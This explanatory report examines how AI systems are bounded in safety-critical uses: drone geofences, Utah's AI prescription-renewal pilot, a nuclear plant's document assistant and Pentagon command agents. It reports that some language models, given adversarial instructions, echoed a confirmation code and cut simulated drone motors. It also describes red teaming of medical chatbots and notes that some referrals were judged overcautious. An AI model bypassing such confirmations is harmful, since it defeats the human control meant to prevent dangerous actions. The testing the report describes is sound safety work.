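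A jet needs a more complex calculation. Singletary and colleagues' system simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, from the jet's current state. That state counts as safe if the simulated jet stays within every limit and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. As the real jet nears a limit, the system gradually blends the backup with the pilot's commands, whereas some older systems switch to the backup abruptly.

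A test pilot tried this system in 14 scenarios over five flights in a modified F-16, with no language model involved. The limits on altitude, g-force and location held every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen scenarios are far too few to establish a very low failure rate, but they help check that the mathematical model matches the real jet.

### Language models flying drones

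In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) tested language models in command of drones. They treat the model as an "untrusted commander" and send its commands through a server, where ordinary code checks altitude, speed and location before the commands reach the autopilot. If the drone's position data are missing or out of date, the server blocks take-offs and new routes but still allows the drone to land, hold or return. In 110 simulated trials where a model was instructed to fly out of the permitted zone, no drone left it. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds.

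The server also required confirmation of dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, but this protection was much weaker. The server replied with a code and a description of the consequences, and the model had to send the code back. This stopped accidental commands, but under adversarial instructions some models returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Only the limits on altitude, speed and location held in every case. A confirmation request should therefore go to a person through a channel the model cannot use, a change that Ramos Silva and Burke leave for future work.

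Even a numerical limit depends on what its numbers are measured from. Their code used several reference points for altitude, and on five occasions this turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground.

Ramos Silva and Burke report that they wrote the 29 tests of the server's protections themselves and ran them in simulation. An automated review found faults they had missed, and six of the tests now check that those faults have not returned. They also flew real quadcopters in a netted cage with a safety pilot. In those flights, models from five companies succeeded in all ten attempts at a single mission that was new to them. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that the server cannot guarantee the model's intent. For example, a drone that stays inside its zone and below its maximum altitude can still fly to the wrong building.

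### When the guarantee no longer applies

The geofence calculation assumes that the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared. With a heavier load it might manage only 4, and would then need 60 metres to stop. It would cross the fence by 10 metres even though the monitor and the simple controller had worked as designed.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose writing such conditions into assume-guarantee contracts. Under such a contract, a component guarantees a property with a stated probability as long as its assumptions hold. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. A policy checker ensures that the plan respects residents' rest periods. A domain checker confirms that the surroundings fall within the robot's operational design domain. It blocks the visit to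 room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dimly lit corridor. A motion controller then guarantees that the robot will not hit anyone, assuming it is inside the domain and below the speed limit.

If the robot rolls onto a wet floor, which the domain excludes, the motion controller's guarantee no longer holds. The robot may still avoid everyone, but the safety argument gives no reason to expect it. In classical assume-guarantee reasoning, even a small breach voids the whole guarantee. The domain checker has to trigger a fallback, such as stopping somewhere safe and calling a member of staff. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the breach, but they say nobody yet has a suitable way to measure the size of a breach for a language model's plans. They also point out that RoboGuard uses its map to write constraints, but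 not to decide whether the robot should be operating there.

They illustrate the effect of a weak component with invented but plausible figures. The policy checker works 95% of the time, the domain checker 90% and the motion controller 92%. If nobody knows how often the components fail together, the chance that all three work is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2, or 77%. If worn or dirty sensors reduce the domain checker to 75%, this minimum falls to 62%. Improving the other two components to 99% then raises it only to 73%.

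A domain checker also needs reliable perception. Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, could recognise the conditions in an automated vehicle's domain. Their own set of 2,320 images covers 232 kinds of sign, road marking, weather and other features. Most of the images show daytime scenes, so they provide little evidence about how well a monitor would work at night.

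### Limits that no calculation can check

Software can tell from a drone's coordinates whether the drone is inside a geofence. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses this kind of check. Choosing which object to approach may require understanding images and language, but range measurements are enough to tell whether moving forward would break a collision limit. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) is stricter, requiring the designer to know the limit as an explicit mathematical function.

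Nobody has such a function for "proportionate" or "clinically sound". In the law of war, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. No sensor measures either quantity, and informed people can disagree about how to compare them. This is a serious difficulty for any proposal to let a model control weapons. Putting the word "proportionate" in a prompt does not solve it, because a prompt is not an enforceable constraint, as Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy*.

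One option is to let a model judge what is safe and have conventional software enforce that judgement. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a system called CORE, in which a vision-language model infers rules for the situation from camera images, since a crowded hallway may call for different behaviour from an empty one. A conventional controller then keeps the robot out of the areas those rules forbid. As with RoboGuard, this can prevent harm that a fixed list of rules would not. But the model's judgement still needs to be tested against that of competent people, however precisely the controller enforces it.

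Another option is a measurable substitute, such as a ban on flying within 500 metres of a hospital or a maximum daily dose of a drug. These limits are useful because they exclude some of the worst outputs, but they don't guarantee that the remaining outputs are safe. For example, a program that limits adult prescriptions of paracetamol to 4 grams a day would permit 3 grams a day for a patient with severe liver disease, for whom that dose could be dangerous.

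## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a test in which Doctronic, a New York company with a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, would use AI to renew residents' prescriptions. The system may renew only existing prescriptions for medicines on a permitted list, which is a measurable substitute for clinical judgement. It must pass difficult cases to a doctor. Doctors check every renewal at first and fewer later.

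These limits exclude many dangerous renewals. But the system has little information beyond patients' answers and pharmacy records, so it can follow every rule and still renew a medicine that has become unsafe.

### What the system may do

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The system may authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. The patient must live in Utah and prove their identity, and can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician in person or remotely.

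The original list had 192 entries in nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health, and no controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excluded injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The claim about monitoring is doubtful, because the list included the diabetes drug metformin and the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

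A list of medicines is a good bound because ordinary software can check whether a drug is on it and doctors can argue about each entry. Utah clinicians got several drugs removed from the list before the launch, and the state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. But a list, like a maximum dose, can't account for the individual patient.

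The system must send a case to a doctor if pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine. It must also do so if a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, but the agreement doesn't define those thresholds. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

### The legal waiver

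Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. A 2024 statute lets the state's AI office and the agency that regulates a profession jointly relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time. Under the Doctronic agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing will not take action against the company for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement gives similar protection to the doctor whose name appears on a renewal.

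The waiver gives the bounds legal force. If the system renewed a drug not on the list, the waiver would not protect Doctronic for that renewal. The state can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason. The first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision.

The waiver does not affect federal law or a patient's right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that neither provision apply to renewals. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* now states that companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must insure against it or cover the cost themselves.

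### Releasing the system in stages

The original agreement had three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state later changed the first threshold so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the AI office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of cholesterol drugs would provide little evidence about blood thinners. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had described the threshold as 250 per class at the launch.

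The groups may still be too broad. The original list had 42 cardiovascular medicines. If the state treats them as one group, 250 renewals average about six per medicine. Most requests will probably be for a few common drugs, so the system could begin acting alone on a medicine that no doctor has seen it renew.

The agreement lists measures for judging each phase, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. It requires doctors to review all cases in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of them. The pilot was still in phase one when the article appeared, seven months after the partnership began.

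### The agreement rates

Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care differs from renewing a prescription for a drug that someone has taken for years.

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the decisions, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample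 was small. The state has begun an independent review.

At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests, and the first doctor would question about 65 of those. A second doctor reviewed the questioned cases, and 97% of all recommended renewals were approved by at least one of the two doctors. At that rate, about 22 of the 720 would have neither doctor's approval.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. The second doctors saw only the renewals that the first doctors had questioned, so their reviews could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also have the second doctors review a random sample of the renewals that the first doctors approved.

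Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. This would help patients who are waiting unnecessarily for a doctor, but the system could also approve some renewals that a doctor should have reviewed. After such a change, the earlier reviews would no longer describe the system in use.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the company has to report only harm it learns about, and a patient who becomes ill may well go to a hospital that does not know how the prescription was renewed.

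### One patient, two renewals

Suppose a 66-year-old woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. Her doctor recently found that the dose was working well. She proves her identity on Doctronic's website and photographs the bottle. The system checks that her name matches the one on the label, reads the drug and dose, and finds no newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records.

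The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and whether it has side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. Nothing in her answers is unusual, so it recommends another 90 days. The pilot is in phase one, so a doctor approves the renewal. The pharmacist can see that it came from an AI system. She pays $4 for the renewal and avoids a long drive.

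Six months later she makes the same request, still within the permitted number of renewals. She has lost a lot of weight, and the same dose now lowers her blood pressure too much. She sometimes feels light-headed when she stands up, but she blames her age and tells the chatbot that she has no side effects. The medicine is still on the list, the dose matches, and nothing in the records conflicts with her answers, so the system renews the prescription. Two weeks later she gets up in the night, faints and breaks her hip.

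This renewal met every formal rule, but the system could not measure her blood pressure. Drug Topics (2026) raised this objection about the same drug and added that a pharmacist could have measured it.

Pharmacy records might not have helped. A changed dose normally creates a new prescription, which the system can find. But if a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a drug, the old prescription may still look active. The AI office's memorandum lists other changes that these records may miss, including a pregnancy, new kidney disease, and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant.

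### Agreement and rare harm

A doctor reviewing the woman's second renewal would probably have approved it too, because the doctor would have seen the same answers and pharmacy records. The pilot would then have counted this dangerous renewal as agreement between the doctor and the AI.

High agreement is still useful evidence, because a system that often misread labels or missed well-known drug interactions would not achieve it. But it is little help in detecting rare harm. Suppose one patient in 500 has a hidden problem that makes renewal dangerous, and the system always misses it. If the system made no other mistakes, it would agree with a perfectly informed doctor 99.8% of the time. A group of 250 patients would also have a 61% chance of including nobody with the problem.

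Later reviews would not reliably find these cases either. In phase three, a 5% sample would include about one in 20 of the dangerous renewals, and the reviewer would have to recognise the danger from the same incomplete record.

The American College of Physicians (2026) makes a similar argument in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board. It wants evaluators to measure whether the system misses clinically significant problems, as well as whether it agrees with a doctor. It also warns of automation bias, in which clinicians trust a computer's recommendations too much. This bias would raise the agreement rate without improving safety.

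Utah could learn more by giving some reviewers information the system did not have, such as recent test results. It could also compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with admissions among similar patients who renew in the usual way. This comparison would need many patients, but it would measure harm directly.

### Whether to require medical records

The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical record, or arrange a free telehealth appointment, before renewing a prescription. In its May memorandum, the office accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of these options, and that Doctronic record why if they decline.

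The office's best reason against a strict rule was that it would exclude some of the people who need the service most. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also noted that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills with little review, and that pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription using only dispensing records. The comparison with pharmacists is weaker, because a pharmacist can speak to the patient in person and may already know them, and because an emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until the prescriber can be reached.

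The memorandum's proposals for riskier drugs are more promising. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding and have current laboratory values on file. Ordinary software can check whether a recent result exists and falls within a set range. Requiring a recent blood-pressure reading for lisinopril would probably have protected the woman in the example.

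### Objections and replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor still approved every renewal.

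That is a good answer for phase one, but the board's concern applies much more strongly to the phases in which a doctor reviews a renewal afterwards or not at all. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

Oskowitz has claimed that the AI system performs more checks than a typical doctor's visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The system may well ask more questions than a busy doctor, but the published results don't support the safety claim.

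The company's better argument is that going without medicine is dangerous. The AI office cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If the system helps enough people keep taking their medicines, it could do more good than harm even if it makes some mistakes a doctor would not. But people also stop taking medicines because of cost or side effects, which easier renewals don't fix. In its update after three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

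Outside security testers reported potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The state replied that the safeguards substantially limit harm to typical users and that hard stops protect controlled substances.

Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system after it has been accepted, without the same scrutiny. Utah has quickly added new uses, but under separate agreements. In October 2026 it announced a renewal pilot with a third company, August AI, whose list of drugs starts with lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

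Another company, Nolla Health, may now use AI to write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% each month. These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, which seems reasonable because the wrong acne cream usually does much less harm than the wrong heart drug.

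### Intended use and the federal regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, already uses a kind of scenario bound. It clears a device for its intended use, which is the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. One FDA device record, reproduced on the site Innolitics, describes software that passes patients' information to a remote care team. The software's intended-use statement excludes automated treatment decisions and any substitution for professional judgement.

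The FDA can act when a company goes beyond a device's cleared use. Citeline's *Second Warning To Utah Company For Promoting Device Outside Intended Use* describes a warning letter to ZYTO Technologies, which was promoting its device for other purposes although it was cleared only to measure changes in the skin's sweat glands.

Intended use works less well as a limit on generative AI. A skin sensor can do little besides measure skin, but a chatbot that its maker offers for general information can still answer a question about stopping a heart drug. Utah's agreement is stricter because it limits which renewals the system may authorise as well as what the company may offer.

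It is unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. The company regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think the system now does things the FDA is supposed to oversee. It also reports that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought permission. Utah cannot waive federal requirements, and its agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits.

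In January 2026 the FDA took no position on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview. By July it had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Other developers cannot tell from its restraint in this case when a generative AI system counts as a medical device. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the states or eventually require authorisation.

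### The Pentagon's tests of medical chatbots

The Pentagon has also looked for medical risks by having clinicians try to make models fail, a method called red teaming. In January 2025 its AI office, CDAO, announced the results of a pilot on military medicine it ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency and other parts of the military compared three language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

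The number of findings depends on how many people took part and how hard they tried, so it is not a failure rate. It also does not show that either use is too dangerous, and the models are now old. The findings are more useful as a source of test cases for later products, which is how CDAO planned to use them. The two uses need different tests because a summary can leave out an allergy that is in the notes, while an advice chatbot can fail to ask about it.

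Utah's doctors review the requests that patients happen to make, so they may wait a long time to see a rare but dangerous one. Red teamers can create such a request on purpose. The state could ask clinicians to play patients like the woman on lisinopril, who has become light-headed but doesn't think it worth mentioning, and count how often the chatbot asks a question that reveals the symptom.

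## A document assistant in a nuclear power plant

The generative AI tool at Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power plant, finds and summarises documents, and the staff decide what to do. Unlike Doctronic's system, which can authorise a supply of medicine, it cannot authorise anything. The tool cannot open or close a valve, but a worker who relies on a wrong summary can, so safety depends on the checks that the plant already applies to people's work. Those checks would become weaker if the tool also helped to write the documents they are based on.

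### What the tool does and where it runs

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs the plant, announced the tool, Neutron Enterprise, in November 2024. It comes from Atomic Canyon, a start-up in nearby San Luis Obispo.

The plant has about 2 billion pages of records, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching them, roughly the working time of seven or eight people. Investigating a problem with one valve took 181 working days, though it is unclear how much of that time was spent searching records.

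PG&E introduced the tool in stages. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that the first users could search only public records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later. This order was sensible because a mistake about an old public filing is less likely to affect work on equipment. Regular use began in August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

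The software runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, without cloud access, so internal documents stay on site. It searches the plant's document databases, and no public account mentions a connection to the reactor controls. Zawalick calls it a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now".

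Running the tool on site protects confidential documents, and keeping it away from the controls prevents it from acting on the reactor, but neither limit makes its summaries more accurate.

PG&E does not appear to have published measured results. Zawalick told Utility Dive in 2024 that hard data on savings would not be available until the tool had been in use for some time. She has since reported higher productivity in certain areas but gave no figures.

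### Answering from retrieved documents

Neutron Enterprise uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software first fetches passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

To make this possible, the software divides the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software does the same to the question and compares the results. A common measure is cosine similarity:

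similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same positions in the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score close to 1 means the passage is probably about the same thing as the question. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt.

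Atomic Canyon trained its own embedding models on the NRC's archive of about 53 million pages, because general-purpose models had struggled with nuclear jargon. The company claims the models' results are 40% more accurate than those of existing products. The claim concerns finding documents, so it gives little indication of how well a language model summarises them.

Retrieval is an input bound because it determines which documents reach the model. A plant can restrict the search to current, approved documents, and a reader can compare the answer with its sources. Good retrieval helps prevent hallucinations, which Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, says are caused by the wrong content. But the model can still give a wrong answer when it has the right content, because it samples its words.

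Errors can enter at every step. Many of Diablo Canyon's records were once on microfiche, and the software that turns scanned pages into text could misread a number. The search could fetch an outdated version of a procedure or miss a passage that uses different words from the query. Even with all the right passages, the model could leave out a condition or fill a gap with something that is true of most plants but not this one.

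### A missing condition

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, A and B, and must always have at least one ready. Pump A has a leaking seal. The maintenance procedure requires staff to confirm that pump B is working before they close pump A's valves, but this requirement appears in a list of precautions several pages before the steps.

A planner asks the assistant how to isolate pump A. The software scores passages for similarity to the question, giving the steps 0.91 and the precaution 0.74, because the precaution is mostly about pump B. It passes only the five highest-scoring passages to the model, and the precaution is not among them. The model's summary is accurate but omits the precaution. The planner schedules the job for that afternoon, when pump B is also out of service for an electrical repair. If a technician closes the valves, the plant will have no emergency cooling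 pump, and staff may not notice until they need one.

Citations would not help much here. They let the planner check what the summary includes, but a missing condition has no citation. Lauderdale argues that document searches are not risky because a worker can search the old way if the AI fails to find something. That works when the search returns nothing, but when the summary omits a condition, it still looks complete, so the planner has no reason to search again.

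Older safeguards could still catch the error. The Markup points out that technicians normally work from the approved procedure, which a wrong summary does not change. A technician who reads the precautions would stop. Control room operators also have to give permission before anyone takes safety equipment out of service, and they track which equipment is already unavailable. Federal rules require US plants to assess the added risk before maintenance. A test of pump A after the repair would come too late. The control room's check is probably the strongest safeguard, because it can reveal the problem with pump B even if nobody has read the precaution.

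PG&E also expects staff to check what the tool returns. Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, saw a demonstration in December 2025 and reported that people still make the decisions and validate the tool's information. But careful checking uses up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

Suppose staff request 20,000 summaries a year and one in 200 leaves out an important condition. If staff read the original 95% of the time, and always notice the condition when they do, they will miss about five omissions a year. If they come to trust the tool and read the original only half the time, they will miss about 50, even though the model's error rate has not changed.

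The other checks should stop most of these errors, as long as the people doing them don't rely on the same summary. If the planner, the technician and the shift manager all use the assistant, one omission could mislead all three. A plant could therefore require the control room to use the original records. Ordinary software could also display a procedure's full list of precautions beside every summary.

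### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators use a graded approach, asking for more evidence about a function when its failure could do more harm. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on principles for AI (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper covers how to manage an AI system according to the consequences of a failure and how much the AI does on its own.

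The regulators have not graded particular document tools in this way, but a plant might apply the two factors as follows.

| Function | What the AI does | What an unnoticed error could cause | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a public regulation | Ranks documents | Wasted time | A sample of searches |
| Summarising a maintenance procedure | Selects what the reader sees | Work under unsafe conditions | Tests for missing conditions, and checks that staff read the original |
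| Drafting a procedure | Proposes text that many workers will follow | The same mistake on every job | Full technical review by people working from the design documents |
| Diagnosing an alarm | Suggests a cause to someone with little time | A late or wrong response | Tests on past and simulated faults |
| Controlling safety equipment | Acts without a person | Damage to the reactor | Proof of a very low failure rate, which no generative model can currently offer |

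Lauderdale has described retrieving records as "a low-risk environment". This is fair for most searches, but the same tool can answer a question about a routine form and one about an emergency pump. A plant should grade the risk of each task separately, because a single grade for the whole product would be too strict for the form or too lax for the pump.

NucNet reports that the regulators also said success would depend on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI systems. In the pump example, too much trust leads the planner to skip the original. If staff trusted the tool too little, they would repeat every search by hand, which would make it pointless.

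CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state in their joint paper that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. In 2023, the NRC began assessing whether its own rules suit AI. A report it sponsored found fewer than 100 gaps, but no practical AI standards from elsewhere that could help fill them.

An NRC official later said that existing regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He warned that it was harder to verify whether an AI system was explainable enough to meet them. This is a much smaller obstacle for a document assistant than for a controller, because a worker can check a summary against its source without understanding how the model produced it.

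The NRC says it published an AI strategy in September 2025 and discussed regulatory and technical questions about AI at a public workshop a year later. It does not appear to have issued specific requirements for document assistants. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes workshops on a more demanding use, where regulators, plant operators and technologists considered a mock safety case for an AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data.

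### Whether the permitted uses will widen

Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a technology policy nonprofit, accepts that AI can make document searches more efficient, but she told The Markup that she did not trust PG&E to stop at one kind of task. Commercial pressure gives her worry some support. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) says that AI companies hope to get five to fifty gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028 and are pressing for faster deployment. The pressure is mainly to build plants, but a hurried regulator may also have less time to examine new software.

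PG&E responds that the tool assists staff, who make the decisions, and that the company is introducing it in stages. Lauderdale adds that the industry's caution will act as a "natural buffer" and that he will want regulation once the uses become risky.

Neither company has promised to limit the tool to document searches, however. When PG&E announced it, Zawalick named maintenance, operations, design and engineering as possible uses. Jordan Tyman, who oversees the project at the plant, has since talked about using it for developing procedures, training and assessments. Kneese's prediction is therefore close to the companies' own plans. The disagreement is about who should examine each new use.

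Using AI to develop procedures needs the most care. At present, a worker can check a summary against a procedure that the tool did not write. If the tool drafts the procedure and leaves out the condition about pump B, later summaries will match it, and a technician who reads every page will find nothing wrong. Only a reviewer who knows the plant's design would be likely to notice the omission.

Other plants are also adopting such tools. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations released a similar assistant, NIVA, to the organisations' member nuclear plants in North America (Atomic Canyon, 2026). NIVA answers questions and finds relevant incidents and lessons from other plants. Its users include Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the answers draw on NRC guides, industry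 standards and technical reports. Even reputable general advice about pumps may be wrong for a particular pump. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting function and plans to pilot it later in 2026.

A competitor, Nuclearn, has already moved closer to operations. It sells a product that combines sensor data with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms, and says that several plants use it (Nuclearn, 2026). In August 2026 it also announced plans for "AI-assisted operator decision support". Such tools may still only give advice, but someone responding to an alarm has much less time to read the source documents than a planner scheduling next week's repair.

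On the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, users can invent new uses in an ordinary chat. A nuclear plant can more easily withhold a new function until someone outside the company has examined it. Diablo Canyon's safety committee would be a natural choice to do this, but it can only make recommendations, and it first learned of PG&E's deal from media reports. The committee had no safety concerns after two visits, but in February 2026 McWhorter advised it to review the plant's use of AI frequently.

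Those reviews would be more useful if PG&E gave the committee test results as well as demonstrations. For summaries of procedures, the plant could take 300 real requests at random and have engineers check the summaries for missing conditions. If they found none, the committee could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of summaries for similar requests omitted a condition. At 20,000 summaries a year, that could still mean nearly 200 with omissions, so staff would have to keep reading the originals.

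## Justifying the limits on AI agents in military command

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a group of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The assistant at Diablo Canyon responds only when asked a question, but these agents work continuously and choose which sources to consult. The department promises to test them rigorously. Test methods can probably improve enough to justify confidence in an agent with a narrow job, but not in one that helps with command in general, because an agent's behaviour changes with what it has read and stored in memory.

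### What Agent Network does

The agents present options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They do not select or strike targets on their own, and the department says commanders stay in charge of every decision. CDAO leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department wants units to eventually share one network of agents instead of building separate tools.

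The ban on striking targets is a valuable output bound, but it doesn't control which options the agents show the commander or leave out. Acting on an option may also take few steps. Agent Network builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a Maven user can pick a target that software has detected, compare the available weapons and order a strike in the same interface.

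The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but also delivery on "aggressive timelines". Its announcement includes no test results or reliability requirements for the agents.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence existing methods can justify. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO bodies, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test behind these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

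One of the paper's five invented command scenarios illustrates the problem. A system tracks the status, readiness and availability of every unit in a theatre of operations by querying reporting systems, supply data and communications networks. When a unit finishes a task, suffers losses or becomes available through redeployment, the system proposes new assignments to the commander without waiting for a request. When more units come under the commander, it starts tracking them and making recommendations about them too.

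In this scenario, the system makes two proposals. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit guarding the approaches to the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts proposals by type would class both as reassignments of a single unit and check only one example. If the tester checked the maintenance move, the move that leaves the main force exposed would go untested.

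A tester can list every unit and every data feed, but not every plan the system could build from them. With only 20 units and 20 tasks, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to give each unit a different task.

The table restates the eight assumptions, with an example of how each could fail in this scenario.

| What testers assume | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | A harmless move and a disastrous one fall in the same class |
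| They know the inputs in advance | The system chooses which reports to query |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | New units arrive with their own databases |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Memory from one run affects the next |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The system accumulates memory while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The system starts to favour fast moves over rested units |
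| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Two agents give valid answers that contradict each other |
| An operator can supervise the system | Proposals arrive faster than an officer can check them |

A human staff breaks most of these assumptions as well. Officers remember, improvise and delegate, and two staffs will write different plans for the same operation. Armies manage this through training, exercises and inspections, without specifying what each officer will do. But they have long experience of how staffs fail, and two officers seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Agents that share a model may well do so, which is why Richard and colleagues suggest buying from several suppliers.

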